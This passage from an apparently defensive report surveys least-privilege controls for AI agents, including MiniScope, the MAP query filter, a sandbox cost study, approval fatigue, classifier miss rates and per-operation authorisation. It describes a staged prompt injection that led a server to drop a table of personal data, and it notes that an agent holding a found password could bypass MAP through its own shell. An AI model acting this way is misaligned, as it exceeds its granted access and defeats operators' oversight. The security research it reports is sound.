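2. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers those calls, treating a scope that covers more tools as more sensitive.
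3. It asks the user to approve any scope that the user hasn't already granted.
4. It checks each call against the granted scopes and passes permitted calls to the service itself, so the agent never handles the user's credentials.

The researchers tested MiniScope with synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Slack and Dropbox. Proprietary language models doing the same calculation reached 70% to 83% of the optimum, while open models reached 20% to 34%. MiniScope slowed agents by at most 7%. It also revealed six real connectors (links between an AI assistant and an outside service) with more permissions than they needed.

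MiniScope has two weaknesses. First, it calculates the smallest permissions the agent's plan needs, so if an attacker has changed the plan, only the user can stop the attack, by refusing the permissions. Second, it measures danger by counting tools, which is imprecise. Its rule would presumably treat the BigQuery permission in Xu's study as safer than the read-only platform permission, although the BigQuery permission allows more changes.

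Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an assistant should share in various imagined situations, and found that granting too much and too little access were both common. They then built a model that predicted people's decisions with 85.1% accuracy, or 66.9% without a record of the person's earlier choices. But a model that predicts what someone would allow will also reproduce that person's tendency to grant too much access.

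For a repeated job like the sales report, an engineer can write the list by hand and test it. The automatic methods are more useful when every request is different. In that case, it seems sensible to draft the list with a calculation or classifier and have a person approve only the most dangerous entries.

### Enforcing limits on database servers

A list has no effect until some system enforces it. The obvious way to limit an MCP server is to give it its own narrow database account, but many servers share one. Ma and colleagues, whose survey found that most database servers request too much, built MAP to enforce limits from the operating system instead. The engineer assigns each server process a ceiling of reading, writing or administering. When the process sends a query, MAP works out the query's class from its first keyword and applies a simple rule:

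allow the query ⇔ class of the query ≤ ceiling of the process

MAP stops a forbidden query before it reaches the database, so a broad credential makes no difference.

Of the 254 servers in the survey, 123 could run. In trials, their legitimate operations still worked under MAP. Thirty-three of them requested superuser or similarly complete access, and MAP blocked the operations researchers injected that exceeded each server's ceiling. Another 31 working servers had database passwords written into their code. With a read-only ceiling, MAP blocked every attempt to change data or delete a table through these servers, even when the password belonged to the most powerful account. The database logs confirmed that the blocked commands never arrived.

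The researchers also staged an attack on a reporting server much like the one in this report's running example. Misleading text in the server's context led it to issue an administrative command that removed a table of users' personal details from the database. With permissions capped at read-only, the same command failed and the ordinary reporting query still worked.

MAP added an average of 28 microseconds to each query and reduced median throughput by 13.6%. An agent that makes 20 database calls a week would lose about half a millisecond over that week. The lower throughput could matter to a company whose database is already near its limit.

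MAP's three classes are as coarse as the survey's, so a server with a writing ceiling can still delete every row in a table. MAP also controls only the processes it monitors, so the ceiling would not apply if the reporting agent found the server's password and connected through its own shell. Ma and colleagues consider separate narrow accounts a strong baseline, so MAP makes most sense as a second layer, or where a company can't yet split a shared account.

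### What tight permissions cost

Davidovich and colleagues measured how restrictions affect coding agents' success rates and costs. They ran 12 agents on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, three times at each of three levels of restriction. Under the strictest level, success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%. The agent built on Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest rise in cost.

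Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible. On the other 82, the runs ended as follows:

| Outcome | No restrictions | Ordinary user account | Strictest sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Most of the loss came from taking away administrator rights, before the researchers restricted files or the network. The agents rarely gave up. In the runs the researchers examined most closely, nearly all the extra cost came from agents building missing tools from source code or finding substitute data. Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, so an accurate description might save some of that effort.

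Removing only excess permissions would probably reduce success less than this, because the sandbox applied the same limits to every task, even when a task needed the permissions they removed. For 50 of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution still worked in the strictest sandbox, and agents' success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be due to chance. For the other 32, the reference solution failed but a different one worked, and success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. An engineer can therefore predict the loss easily by running a known solution under the new limits before any agent tries the task.

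Asking people for approval creates a different problem, because people who see many requests may stop reading them. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope needed confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. Tu and Tu cite Anthropic's finding that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. This suggests that users would often approve a harmful request, though it doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been reasonable.

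Anthropic responded with an automatic mode for Claude Code in which classifiers make many of these decisions, so users are interrupted less often. According to Tu and Tu, it missed 17% of a curated set of 52 overeager actions, while outside testing found a miss rate as high as 81% and that the classifier did not examine 36.8% of actions.

A team that gets too many failures or prompts can also restore the broad account. If 23% of tasks lose a permission they need, as in Noyan's test, an agent that runs 100 tasks a day will cause 23 problems a day, and giving it the administrator's password would fix them all. The excess permissions would then go unnoticed, for the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave. Granting only the missing permission, with an expiry date, avoids this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging any such system by its false denials, the burden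 on users and the delay, as well as by the attacks it prevents. A company that tracks these can notice growing pressure to restore the broad account before someone does it.

### When the task needs a dangerous permission

Suppose the reporting agent must also delete the records of customers who ask the company to remove their data. It then needs permission to delete customer records, so removing excess permissions would leave that permission in place. Noyan's results show that most of the remaining danger can come from permissions a task needs. After the classifier narrowed the permissions, the average test task kept permissions with a total weight of 4.89 out of 31. Needed permissions made up 4.36 of that, or 89%, and excess permissions made up the other 0.53.

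The company can still make the permission narrower than the vendor's catalogue allows. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out in *PAuth* that current systems authorise a whole kind of operation, such as transferring money, even when the user's task implies only one operation, such as sending $100 to Bob. They propose authorising only the operations the task implies. The agent could then delete the customer who asked to be deleted, but no others. This depends on interpreting the request correctly, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that requests can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

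A person can also approve each deletion. Teaching slides from UT Austin recommend that an approval cover one exact action, including its content and target, and lapse if anything changes before the action happens. They also recommend checking the result directly, because the agent's own report is not evidence.

Limits on quantity and speed help too. If the company has 50,000 customers and about five ask for deletion each day, it could cap the agent at ten deletions a day and review them every evening. A malfunction could then delete at most ten records before the review, instead of all 50,000. A delay before deletions become final, like the one Railway introduced, would let the company restore those ten, provided the agent can't shorten the delay.

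None of these measures helps if somebody impersonates a customer and the reviewer believes the request. The agent would delete the wrong record, with approval and within its daily limit. Preventing that depends on the judgement of the model and the reviewer. Training a model to be more careful may improve its judgement, but Tu and Tu regard such training as an addition to permission checks and sandboxes, not a replacement. If the remaining risk is still too high, the company should give the job to someone else.
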